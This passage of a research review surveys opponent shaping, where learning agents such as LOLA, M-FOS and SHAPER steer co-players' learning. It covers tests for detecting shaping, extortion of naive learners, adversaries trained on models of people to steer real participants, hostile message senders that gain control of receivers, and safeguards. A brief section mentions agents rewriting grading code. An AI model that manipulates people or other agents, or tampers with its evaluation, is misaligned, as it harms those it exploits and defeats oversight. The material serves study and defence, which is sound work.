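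These are small experiments from 2020, but methods for training shapers work similarly. The genetic algorithm that trained M-FOS also keeps whole candidates that did well, and it scores them after a hundred episodes of the co-player's learning, so it reveals the incentive by design. The choice of partners can also reveal the incentive. Weis and colleagues did this with mixed partners, without changing the rewards.

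A unit test for shaping should therefore use the same outer training loop and kinds of partner as the real training. The two-number game would be a reasonable start. If x settles above 0 over many runs with different starting values, the method reveals the incentive. If x stays at 0, the method probably hides it, since a lack of capacity is unlikely to be the reason in such a simple game. That inference is much weaker in a larger game. With M-FOS, for example, PPO did not find the way to exploit LOLA that the genetic algorithm found.

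### Context swapping and the recommender

Context swapping, the remedy Krueger and colleagues propose, is also useful as a test. Several learners rotate through the same number of copies of an environment, spending one step in each. If a learner gives up reward to improve its environment, the next learner there gets the benefit. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training. The main exception was population-based training with only ten learners and an interval of one step, where up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. With Q-learning, context swapping prevented every failure.

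Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. When the recommender puts an article at the top, the visiting type of user becomes more interested in that topic, and that type's share of future visits changes according to how much it liked the article. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. They ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, both with and without population-based training every ten steps.

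Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and farther. The mix of users changed faster as well, typically collapsing to a single type within a few hundred steps. Since accurate recommenders might change their users more anyway, Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training was associated with more change above 60% accuracy, but less change at low accuracy. They take this as a sign that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

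Context swapping did not noticeably reduce the change in users when combined with population-based training. The copies of the environment started out the same but diverged, so a recommender that had learned to serve one population moved to another with different interests.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds and found a more serious problem. Context swapping at first slowed learning, which kept users' interests closer to where they had started, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted more. Farquhar and colleagues also point out that each learner eventually returns to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

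Their own method gives a better comparison. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if users had interests that the recommender could not influence, such as their initial interests. This reduced the drift with little effect on accuracy. The difference in drift between these recommenders and ordinary ones gives a rough estimate of how much the incentive caused. Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some, because users in this simulation become more interested in whatever they see. A tester who finds that a co-player has changed therefore needs a similar baseline before concluding that the learner had an incentive to change it.

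### Whether a learner pursues it

The tester should first check that the co-player can learn, since beginners in the Coin Game often could not. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* recommends checking that beginners learn when they face an experienced naive player. That player is also a useful baseline. On the paper's larger grid, it earned 6.33 per episode against beginners, while SHAPER earned 22.44, so experience alone doesn't explain SHAPER's result.

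The two-number game shows how different learners should respond to two of the tests. Each entry is the x that player 1 settles on.

| Player 1 | η = 0.1 | η = 0.2 | Player 2 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LOLA, using the true η | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| LOLA, always assuming η = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Looks ten updates ahead | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Looks ahead without limit | 1 | 1 | 0 |

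#### Freezing the co-player

The tester stops the co-player's updates and compares the learner's behaviour before and after the freeze with the best reply to the co-player's current policy. In the two-number game, the best reply is always x = 0. A LOLA player that holds x at 0.1 while player 2 learns gives up 0.005 in payoff. If it moves to x = 0 after the freeze, it probably gave up that payoff to influence player 2's future updates.

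If the learner stays at 0.1, it may be relying on a false prediction, as the LOLA player with a fixed η does, or it may be unable to adapt. Kenton and colleagues distinguish interventions that an agent can take into account when choosing its policy from interventions made after that choice. Only the first kind tests whether the policy depends on the co-player's learning, so a learner without memory has to train again with the frozen co-player.

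The test finds no sacrifice if the learner was already playing a best reply before the freeze, but such a learner can still be steering the other player. If x carried no penalty in the two-number game, every x would be a best reply, including the ever-rising x of a LOLA player. A sacrifice can also have causes other than steering. For example, a tit-for-tat player keeps cooperating with someone who always cooperates, although defecting would score higher, and it may be following a fixed rule that has nothing to do with learning.

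The timing of the comparison also matters. After such a freeze, SHAPER soon switched to the best reply, whereas the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, kept using its shaping strategy. A test that covered only later episodes would therefore have detected shaping by the Good Shepherd but not by SHAPER.

Freezing parameters may not be enough if the co-player has a memory and still adapts within an episode, like the frozen network in Weis and colleagues' second stage. Extortion could then be the learner's best reply, so this test would show no sacrifice. The tester could instead replace the co-player with a fixed strategy that copies its recent behaviour but doesn't adapt.

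#### Varying the learning rate

A learner that steers its co-player may behave differently when the co-player's learning rate η changes, so varying η is one test for shaping. Doubling η doubles the x of a LOLA player that knows the true rate, while a naive learner stays at 0. The test misses two shapers in the table. One always assumes the same rate, and the other looks so far ahead that only player 2's final response affects its choice. Including a rate of zero would detect the far-sighted one.

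The test can also give a false positive, because the co-player's learning rate affects which policies the learner faces. In Wolfe and Plotkin's population, naive learners moved from defection to generous tit-for-tat when their learning rates varied. A tester should therefore run a naive learner through the same changes and compare it with the suspected shaper when their co-players have similar policies.

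A related test is to change the co-player's starting policy. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, shapers stopped cooperating sooner when their co-players started out more cooperative than when the co-players still had to learn to cooperate. This fits a learner that teaches cooperation in order to exploit it. But each kind of co-player had its own shaper, so no single shaper had to recognise which kind it faced.

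#### Swapping co-players between updates

The tester applies context swapping to co-players by training several learners at once and moving every co-player to a different learner after each update. In the two-number game, a learner that raises x now lowers its own reward, while the benefit goes to whichever learner meets that player 2 next. If training under these conditions makes x fall to 0, the original shaping depended on meeting the same co-player again. The test requires more co-players than the number of updates over which the learner's training adds up returns. M-FOS adds up returns over 100 episodes, so it would need more than 100 co-players.

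Shaping that continues after the swap is harder to interpret. LOLA would keep shaping because its update rule includes the opponent's predicted update, whether or not it will ever play the updated opponent. The learners may also share one network, in which case the network that bears the loss from shaping also gains from it through another copy of itself, and the incentive remains.

Swapping can also stop shaping because a learner that faces a new partner after every update may never learn enough about any of them to play well. The tester can check for this by measuring how well the learner plays against a rotating set of fixed partners. If it plays badly there too, swapping has hurt its general play as well as its incentive to shape.

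#### Removing memory across episodes

Many shapers use memory to track how a co-player changes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* tested whether SHAPER needs this memory by clearing it between episodes of matching pennies. SHAPER's average reward against a naive learner fell from 0.5 to 0 when episodes lasted two rounds, but stayed at 0.5 when they lasted 100. In the longer episodes, SHAPER could learn enough about its co-player before its memory was cleared.

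If clearing the learner's memory lowers its return, the learner was using information from earlier episodes, but perhaps only to work out the co-player's current policy. In matching pennies, even a player that never tries to influence anyone needs to know which side its co-player favours. The tester should therefore also clear the learner's memory when it faces co-players that don't learn. If its return falls just as much there, the learner was probably using its memory to respond to its co-players rather than to shape them.

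Shaping may still be present when return does not change, as the 100-round episodes show. A fixed extortion strategy can steer learners even though it remembers only the last round. Extra memory is also not enough to produce shaping, since giving a naive language model a count of past moves did not make it a shaper.

### What a score against fixed partners can miss

A common way to evaluate a finished policy is to score it against partners that don't change. This can fail to detect shaping, and the remedy depends on where the shaping takes place.

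| Learner | What the score can miss | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and Advantage Alignment | A shaping term that operates only during training | Repeat the training without the term |
| M-FOS, SHAPER and ShapeLLM | Steering from one episode to the next | Run many episodes with new co-players that learn |
| The Good Shepherd | The effect of its fixed policy on learners | Train new learners against it |
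| In-context learners | Steering within an episode | Use partners that adapt within an episode |

The problem is clearest for Advantage Alignment. In the climate simulation of Duque and colleagues, training uses a shaping term for each other player, but the finished policy chooses its moves without computing these terms. Someone who sees only the policy might find that it reciprocates but be unable to tell whether a shaping term, a mixture of training partners or a programmer produced that behavior.

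A tester can hold the parameters of M-FOS and SHAPER fixed as long as their memory keeps working. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* paired trained shapers with one another without updating their parameters, and those with memory could still change their behaviour during a trial. But if the tester clears the memory after every episode or runs only one episode, a shaper that waits to see how its co-player changes may look like an ordinary player.

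Training new naive learners against a finished policy avoids much of this trouble because it measures the policy's effect on learning directly. For comparison, new learners should also train against a naive player's finished policy. This test can't show whether the policy would change if its effect on learners changed, so Press and Dyson's strategy, which consists of four fixed probabilities, would be classified as a strong shaper.

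## Judging the risks and choosing safeguards

A tester who finds that a policy steers other learners still has to decide whether the steering does harm.

### When shaping does harm

In the original two-number game, a far-sighted player 1 holds x at 1, which helps player 2. If player 2 also loses 2 for each unit of x, player 1 still holds x at 1, but player 2 ends up with −1.5.

Any one of three changes would bring x back to 0. Player 1 could become a naive learner, which ignores its influence on y. Player 2 could stop learning, so that raising x no longer earns player 1 anything. Or player 1 could count player 2's return at half the weight of its own. Once y has caught up with x, player 1's objective would then be

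(x − x²/2) + ½(x²/2 − 2x) = −x²/4

which is highest at x = 0. This kind of harm therefore needs a gap in foresight, a co-player that keeps learning from the interaction, and a selfish objective.

Giving both players equal foresight closes the gap that lets one exploit the other, but they may still fight. Two LOLA players, for example, look equally far ahead, yet they crash in Chicken and pedal too hard in the tandem game.

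### The case for shaping

Forbidding all shaping also carries a risk, because in some games it may leave every player worse off. Naive learners end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, whereas two LOLA or M-FOS players mostly cooperate. In Stag Hunt, shapers also led naive learners to the better outcome.

Even exploitation can raise the agents' total reward. M-FOS and a naive learner together average −2.65 per round, compared with −3.96 for two naive learners, but the naive learner's average falls from −1.98 to −2.14.

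The same thing happens on a larger scale in the Coin Game. Lu and colleagues reported that a naive learner playing against M-FOS picked up more coins of its own colour, which looks like cooperation, but its score fell from 4.25 to −24.62. The two players' combined score rose from 8.50 to 19.64, less than half of what two M-FOS players achieved together. These results don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that M-FOS guides a naive partner towards socially optimal cooperation in this game. To judge whether shaping helps a co-player, a tester has to compare its own return with what it would get without the shaper.

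### Adversaries trained on models of people

M-FOS trains on millions of co-players that learn from scratch, which nobody can do with people. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used a model of people instead. They fitted a small recurrent network to records of people making ordinary choices, until it predicted what a person would do next. They then froze its weights, used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, and tested the adversary on new people recruited online.

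| Task | People used to fit the model | People tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose one of two squares | 484 | 157 | People chose the adversary's target 70% of the time |
| Press a key for one shape but not another | 770 | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random |
| Trust game, selfish adversary | 232 | 209 | The adversary earned more than a random or a fair one |
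| Trust game, fair adversary | 232 | 155 | The gap in earnings was smaller than with a random or a selfish one |

In the first task, people saw a smiling or a sad face after each choice. The adversary decided beforehand which squares would give a reward, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. In simulations, it got round this limit by rewarding the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to choose that square and see them.

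This success depended on a good model of the particular learner. An adversary trained on Q-learners got them to choose its target 73.4% of the time, but its rate fell to 58.1% against the model of people. The adversary trained on the model of people reached only 55.2% against Q-learners. M-FOS also did worse against learners it hadn't trained on.

The second task is weaker evidence of shaping. The adversary never saw anyone's responses and could only reorder 350 trials. In a tenth of these, people had to hold back from pressing the key. The adversary moved more of those trials towards the end, when people made more mistakes. This exploits lapses of attention and doesn't require changing what anyone learns.

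The trust game is the closest to the games that shapers play. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary chose how much to send back. The selfish adversary, whose reward was its own earnings, repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If someone sent very little in an early round, it returned up to 75% to encourage them to send more.

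The fair adversary was penalized for the final difference between its earnings and the person's. To close that gap, it first had to build trust. If a person sends 10 of their 20 units, the adversary receives 30 and can leave both with 20 by returning a third. If the person sends only 4, they keep 16 and the adversary receives 12, so no repayment can close the gap. The fair adversary repaid more than the selfish one, and people sent more as the game went on. But its objective gave no weight to total earnings, so 20 units each scored the same as 30 each, which both could earn if the person sent everything and got half back.

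Both trust-game adversaries came from the same training method and the same model of people, so the difference in how they treated people came from their objectives. These results show that a learner can steer people towards either kind of outcome in a short game. They don't show lasting changes in anyone's behavior, and the stakes were small. Participants received 40 cents for taking part, plus a cent for each smiling face or unit earned. In the first task the adversary also controlled the rewards, which a company running an online platform might be able to do but an ordinary co-player would not.

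### Steering a learner with messages alone

A learner can influence another's training without playing in the game. In *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), a sender added messages to the observations of another learner, the receiver. The messages did not hide any of the original observations or affect the task or its rewards. The sender could not see the receiver's actions or parameters, and it had to follow one fixed rule throughout the receiver's training. An outer loop adjusted that rule only after the receiver had finished training, then started again with a new receiver.

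In three simulated control tasks and a simplified video game, a hostile sender greatly reduced the receiver's reward during training, and a friendly one helped it learn faster. In another experiment on the control tasks, the sender taught the receiver associations that made it possible to control its behaviour with messages after training. This worked on receivers the sender had never encountered, although they used the same learning method as those it had trained on.

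The weakness comes from how neural networks generalise. A network uses the same parameters in many situations, so learning from one situation can undo what it learned in another, and the hostile messages seem to make this more likely. Lu and colleagues proved that the messages have no effect on a learner that stores a separate entry for each situation, provided its starting policy is the same for every message. A learner guaranteed to find the best policy will still find it, though the messages may delay it considerably.

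Foresight mattered here too. Lu and colleagues compared their far-sighted sender with one that kept updating while the receiver learned, which gave it more ways to interfere. The receiver eventually learned to ignore the second sender, probably because that sender did not plan for the receiver's long-term development. For the simplest task, the far-sighted sender needed to practice on more than eight million receivers, each trained from scratch. This took only two hours on four graphics processors, so the amount of computing required would not stop anyone who had a good copy of the receiver's learning method.

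The sender's objective is also unusual. LOLA and M-FOS shape a co-player's learning to increase their own return, but this sender has no separate return in the game. In the first experiments, its objective was the receiver's average reward over the whole of training, which a hostile sender lowers and a friendly one raises. That average depends partly on how fast the receiver learns. Of the shapers discussed so far, this sender comes closest to having a goal about training itself, and that goal comes from the objective its designers wrote.

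### The M-FOS authors' safety argument

In a Cooperative AI Foundation post, the M-FOS team argues that highly capable agents may extort weaker ones by default, and that naive learning and LOLA are unsafe for real-world use. M-FOS exploited weaker learners although it had no special incentive to do so. The team contrasts this with research on people, a significant minority of whom play generously under equal incentives but switch to extortion when offered something extra, such as a job.

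The post then defends publishing M-FOS as a way to reveal weaknesses in learning algorithms so that others can fix them before an attacker finds them, as security researchers do with software. It says that people could misuse M-FOS but that the benefits are likely to be much larger. It also suggests that wider use of M-FOS could offer protection, since M-FOS players cooperate with each other.

Selfish shapers don't extort others in every setting. They did in the prisoner's dilemma with a naive co-player, but the same selfish objective led to the best result for both players in Stag Hunt. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS trained with PPO cooperated with LOLA. It is safer to conclude that selfish shapers will tend to exploit others when doing so increases their reward and their training lets them discover it.

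The comparison with software security is also imperfect, because a report of a software flaw is most useful when someone can repair the flaw, and the post offers no repair that would stop M-FOS from exploiting a naive learner while letting the learner keep learning as before. Publication usefully warns builders not to rely on naive learners, but it also gives a working method to anyone who wants to exploit the ones already in use.

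Wider adoption is the least convincing part of the argument. Ordinary extorters do badly against each other, which limits how far extortion can spread. The post cites an estimate of about 40% for human populations and puts the figure for M-FOS at zero, because its players cooperate among themselves. But this cooperation also removes the limit, because M-FOS could do well against its own kind while exploiting everyone else. It could then keep spreading as long as weaker learners remained, and if people or simple programs kept entering the population, the exploitation would never end. M-FOS players also don't reliably cooperate with partners they haven't trained with.

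The post also raises the problem that if the best defence against a shaper is a more far-sighted learner, builders will have to keep buying more computing power, and those who can't afford it will be exploited. A learner trained against M-FOS might in turn learn to exploit it.

### Shaping outside experiments

None of the studies discussed here observed shaping in a deployed system. They used simulated games or short experiments with volunteers. Lu and colleagues suggested that M-FOS could one day shape trading models, recommenders and other systems that train on real-world data, but they did not test this. The ethics statement in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* also describes exploitation of deployed agents as a future risk. According to the paper, this risk would probably arise if language models keep training on data from their interactions with other agents, because an agent could then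 influence a model's training without any access to the model.

Shaping is a different problem from an agent tampering with its own evaluation. An agent that rewrites its grading code or changes its test settings raises its score without changing what any other agent learns. Agents that cooperate in tampering aren't shaping anyone either, unless some of them act in order to change what others will learn. Incidents of tampering are therefore evidence about how agents treat rules and oversight, but not that they shape co-players.

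The lack of observed cases is only weak evidence that deployed systems don't shape each other. To recognise shaping, an investigator would need records of the co-player's updates and a comparison with similar learners that had not met the suspected shaper. Two companies whose agents trade with each other would probably not share such records.

### Changing what the shaper values

Some safeguards are in the hands of whoever builds the shaper, and others protect a co-player from a shaper built by someone else.

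| Safeguard | Who has to adopt it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding the average return of all players | The shaper's builder | Some of the shaper's own return |
| Learned concern for the co-player | Both builders | Access to each other's losses and gradients |
| Blocking the gradient path | The shaper's builder | Reciprocity |
| Path-specific objectives | The shaper's builder | A model of how the co-player would otherwise have learned |
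| Rotating co-players | Whoever runs the training | Many co-players and no lasting partnerships |
| Punishing or refusing an extorter | The co-player's builder | Lost return for both players |
| Less learning from live interaction | The co-player's builder | Slower adaptation |

Rewarding a shaper with the average return of all players has produced cooperation in at least one case. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's post, M-FOS trained this way taught every co-player it met in the prisoner's dilemma to cooperate, and by the end both players always cooperated. With this reward, M-FOS scores about −1 per round against a naive learner, half a point less than when it exploits one.

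But a higher total can come with a very unequal division. In the original two-number game, the returns add up to x once y has caught up, so a far-sighted player 1 that maximises the sum raises x without limit. At x = 10, player 1 has lost 40 and player 2 has gained 50. The summed reward in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* had a milder form of this problem. It led to a shaper that cooperates with a defector, so the co-player gets 4 and the shaper gets nothing, although mutual cooperation would give them 3 each.

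A shaper with enough foresight should be able to avoid that result, because punishing defection now could raise the total from 4 to 6 later. M-FOS looks 100 updates ahead and the language model only five, which may explain why only M-FOS reached full cooperation. An agent that values everyone's return equally is also easy for selfish agents to exploit, as happened when generous language models bargained with greedy ones.

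In *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024), each player learns how much to care about the other's loss. Player 1 lowers L₁ + c₁L₂ and player 2 lowers L₂ + c₂L₁, where L₁ and L₂ are their losses and c₁ and c₂ are the learned weights. A positive weight means goodwill and a negative one means hostility. The players update their policies with SOS and adjust the weights more slowly. Each estimates how the other's weight has responded to changes in its own, so goodwill can grow if the other player returns it.

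If the weights reach a point where c₁c₂ = 1, then

c₂(L₁ + c₁L₂) = L₂ + c₂L₁

and both players are lowering the same function, apart from a constant factor. Shaping alone doesn't give two players a shared objective, but here they have one. On the tandem, both weights settled near 1 and each player's loss was about −0.25, the best they can do together if they share the work equally. In a version of Stag Hunt, the players got 3.99 each, compared with 0.90 for LOLA and SOS players. Their weights there rose above 9, so each player counted the other's payoff more than nine times as heavily as its own. The gain was smaller in 5,000 randomly generated games, where the average total payoff was 2.84, compared with 2.59 for LOLA.

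This safeguard works poorly unless both players adopt it. LOLA has no weight that can adjust to the other player's goodwill, and it exploited the new method in the tandem game. Against a player using competitive gradient descent in the prisoner's dilemma, the method began to act against its opponent and got a worse result. In Stag Hunt, it got only the safe payoff of 1 against every other kind of learner. Qiao and colleagues note that their way of estimating the other player's response may not work in games with three or more players.

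### Removing the incentive to shape

A builder can leave the shaper selfish but stop its training from rewarding influence over others. For LOLA, this takes a single stop-gradient. A stop-gradient wouldn't help with M-FOS, which never differentiates through its co-player. Its builder could instead score each episode separately, but a poorly chosen outer loop may bring the incentive back, as population-based training did in Krueger and colleagues' unit tests. Separate scoring also leaves in-context learners able to shape each other within a single episode.

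The path-specific objectives of Farquhar and colleagues are more selective. They are meant for "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where good outcomes are hard to define and influence can easily do damage. The method only removes the agent's incentive to control these things, and doesn't try to write a better reward for them.

For a shaper, the delicate part would be the co-player's policy. In the two-number game, a builder could compute player 1's score using the y that player 2 would have learned if x had stayed at 0. Raising x would then only lower player 1's score, so player 1 would leave it at 0.

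An agent with no incentive to shape another agent's learning can still influence it. Farquhar and colleagues consider this safe only if the delicate part of the environment, here the other agent's learning, is stable enough that unplanned influence doesn't push it toward a bad outcome. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't meet that condition, because naive learners teach each other to defect even though they have no incentive to shape each other. Removing the incentive in this game prevents extortion, but it also removes the reason to teach cooperation.

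Rotating co-players has the same drawback and is also unreliable. It failed in Krueger and colleagues' simulated recommender, and they concluded that builders need other remedies.

### Protecting the co-player

The developer of a co-player usually cannot change the shaper. The Cooperative AI Foundation's post suggests that learners could detect extortion and then punish the extorter, refuse to play, or report it to a trusted authority. Punishment can hurt the extorter more than the punisher. For example, when a co-player stops cooperating with an extortion strategy that has a factor of three, it loses 0.43 per round and the extorter loses three times as much.

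Whether this works depends on how the extorter responds. An extorter that is still learning may offer better terms, but one with a fixed strategy won't, and the co-player then loses 0.43 per round without gaining anything. Extortion is also difficult to detect. Press and Dyson's strategies keep the two players' gains in a constant ratio, which a patient observer could notice, but M-FOS switched between extortion and defection against naive learners, so no single ratio would reveal it.

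A willingness to punish can also come from the objective. Qiao and colleagues tested fixed weights on the other player's payoff in the ultimatum game, and the equal split emerged when the proposer's weight was 1 and the responder's was −1. A responder with that weight values the 8–2 split at 2 − 8 = −6, so it prefers to reject the offer, which is worth 0. The fair result depended on the responder's hostility, which could do damage in a game with more room for conflict.

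A simpler safeguard is to have the learner switch to a safe strategy whenever its average return stays below the level that strategy guarantees. The learner would need to know only its own payoffs. In matching pennies, for example, a player can guarantee itself an average of zero by tossing a coin, yet in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* a naive learner lost 0.9 per round to SHAPER. The naive language model in the prisoner's dilemma also ended up far below what it could have guaranteed itself. This safeguard would not stop ordinary extortion, which leaves the co-player slightly above the guaranteed level, and a learner that switches too quickly may abandon a partner that was about to cooperate.

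The most direct protection is to learn less from live interaction. If a co-player's parameters don't change during play, nobody can shape them through play. The builder can still retrain the system periodically on checked records. To guard against influence through messages, Lu and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the task to filter out inputs that an outsider might control. This is hard for a language model, because its work often depends on the messages it receives.

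A system with frozen weights can still adapt through its memory or prompt, which is why Weis and colleagues' new learners could learn to extort a frozen network. Clearing the memory between partners limits this adaptation, but also makes the system forget who has cheated it. And because its weights never update, the system will keep making the same mistake against anyone who discovers it. A builder who freezes a system should train new learners against it before release to find out what they can gain by exploiting it.
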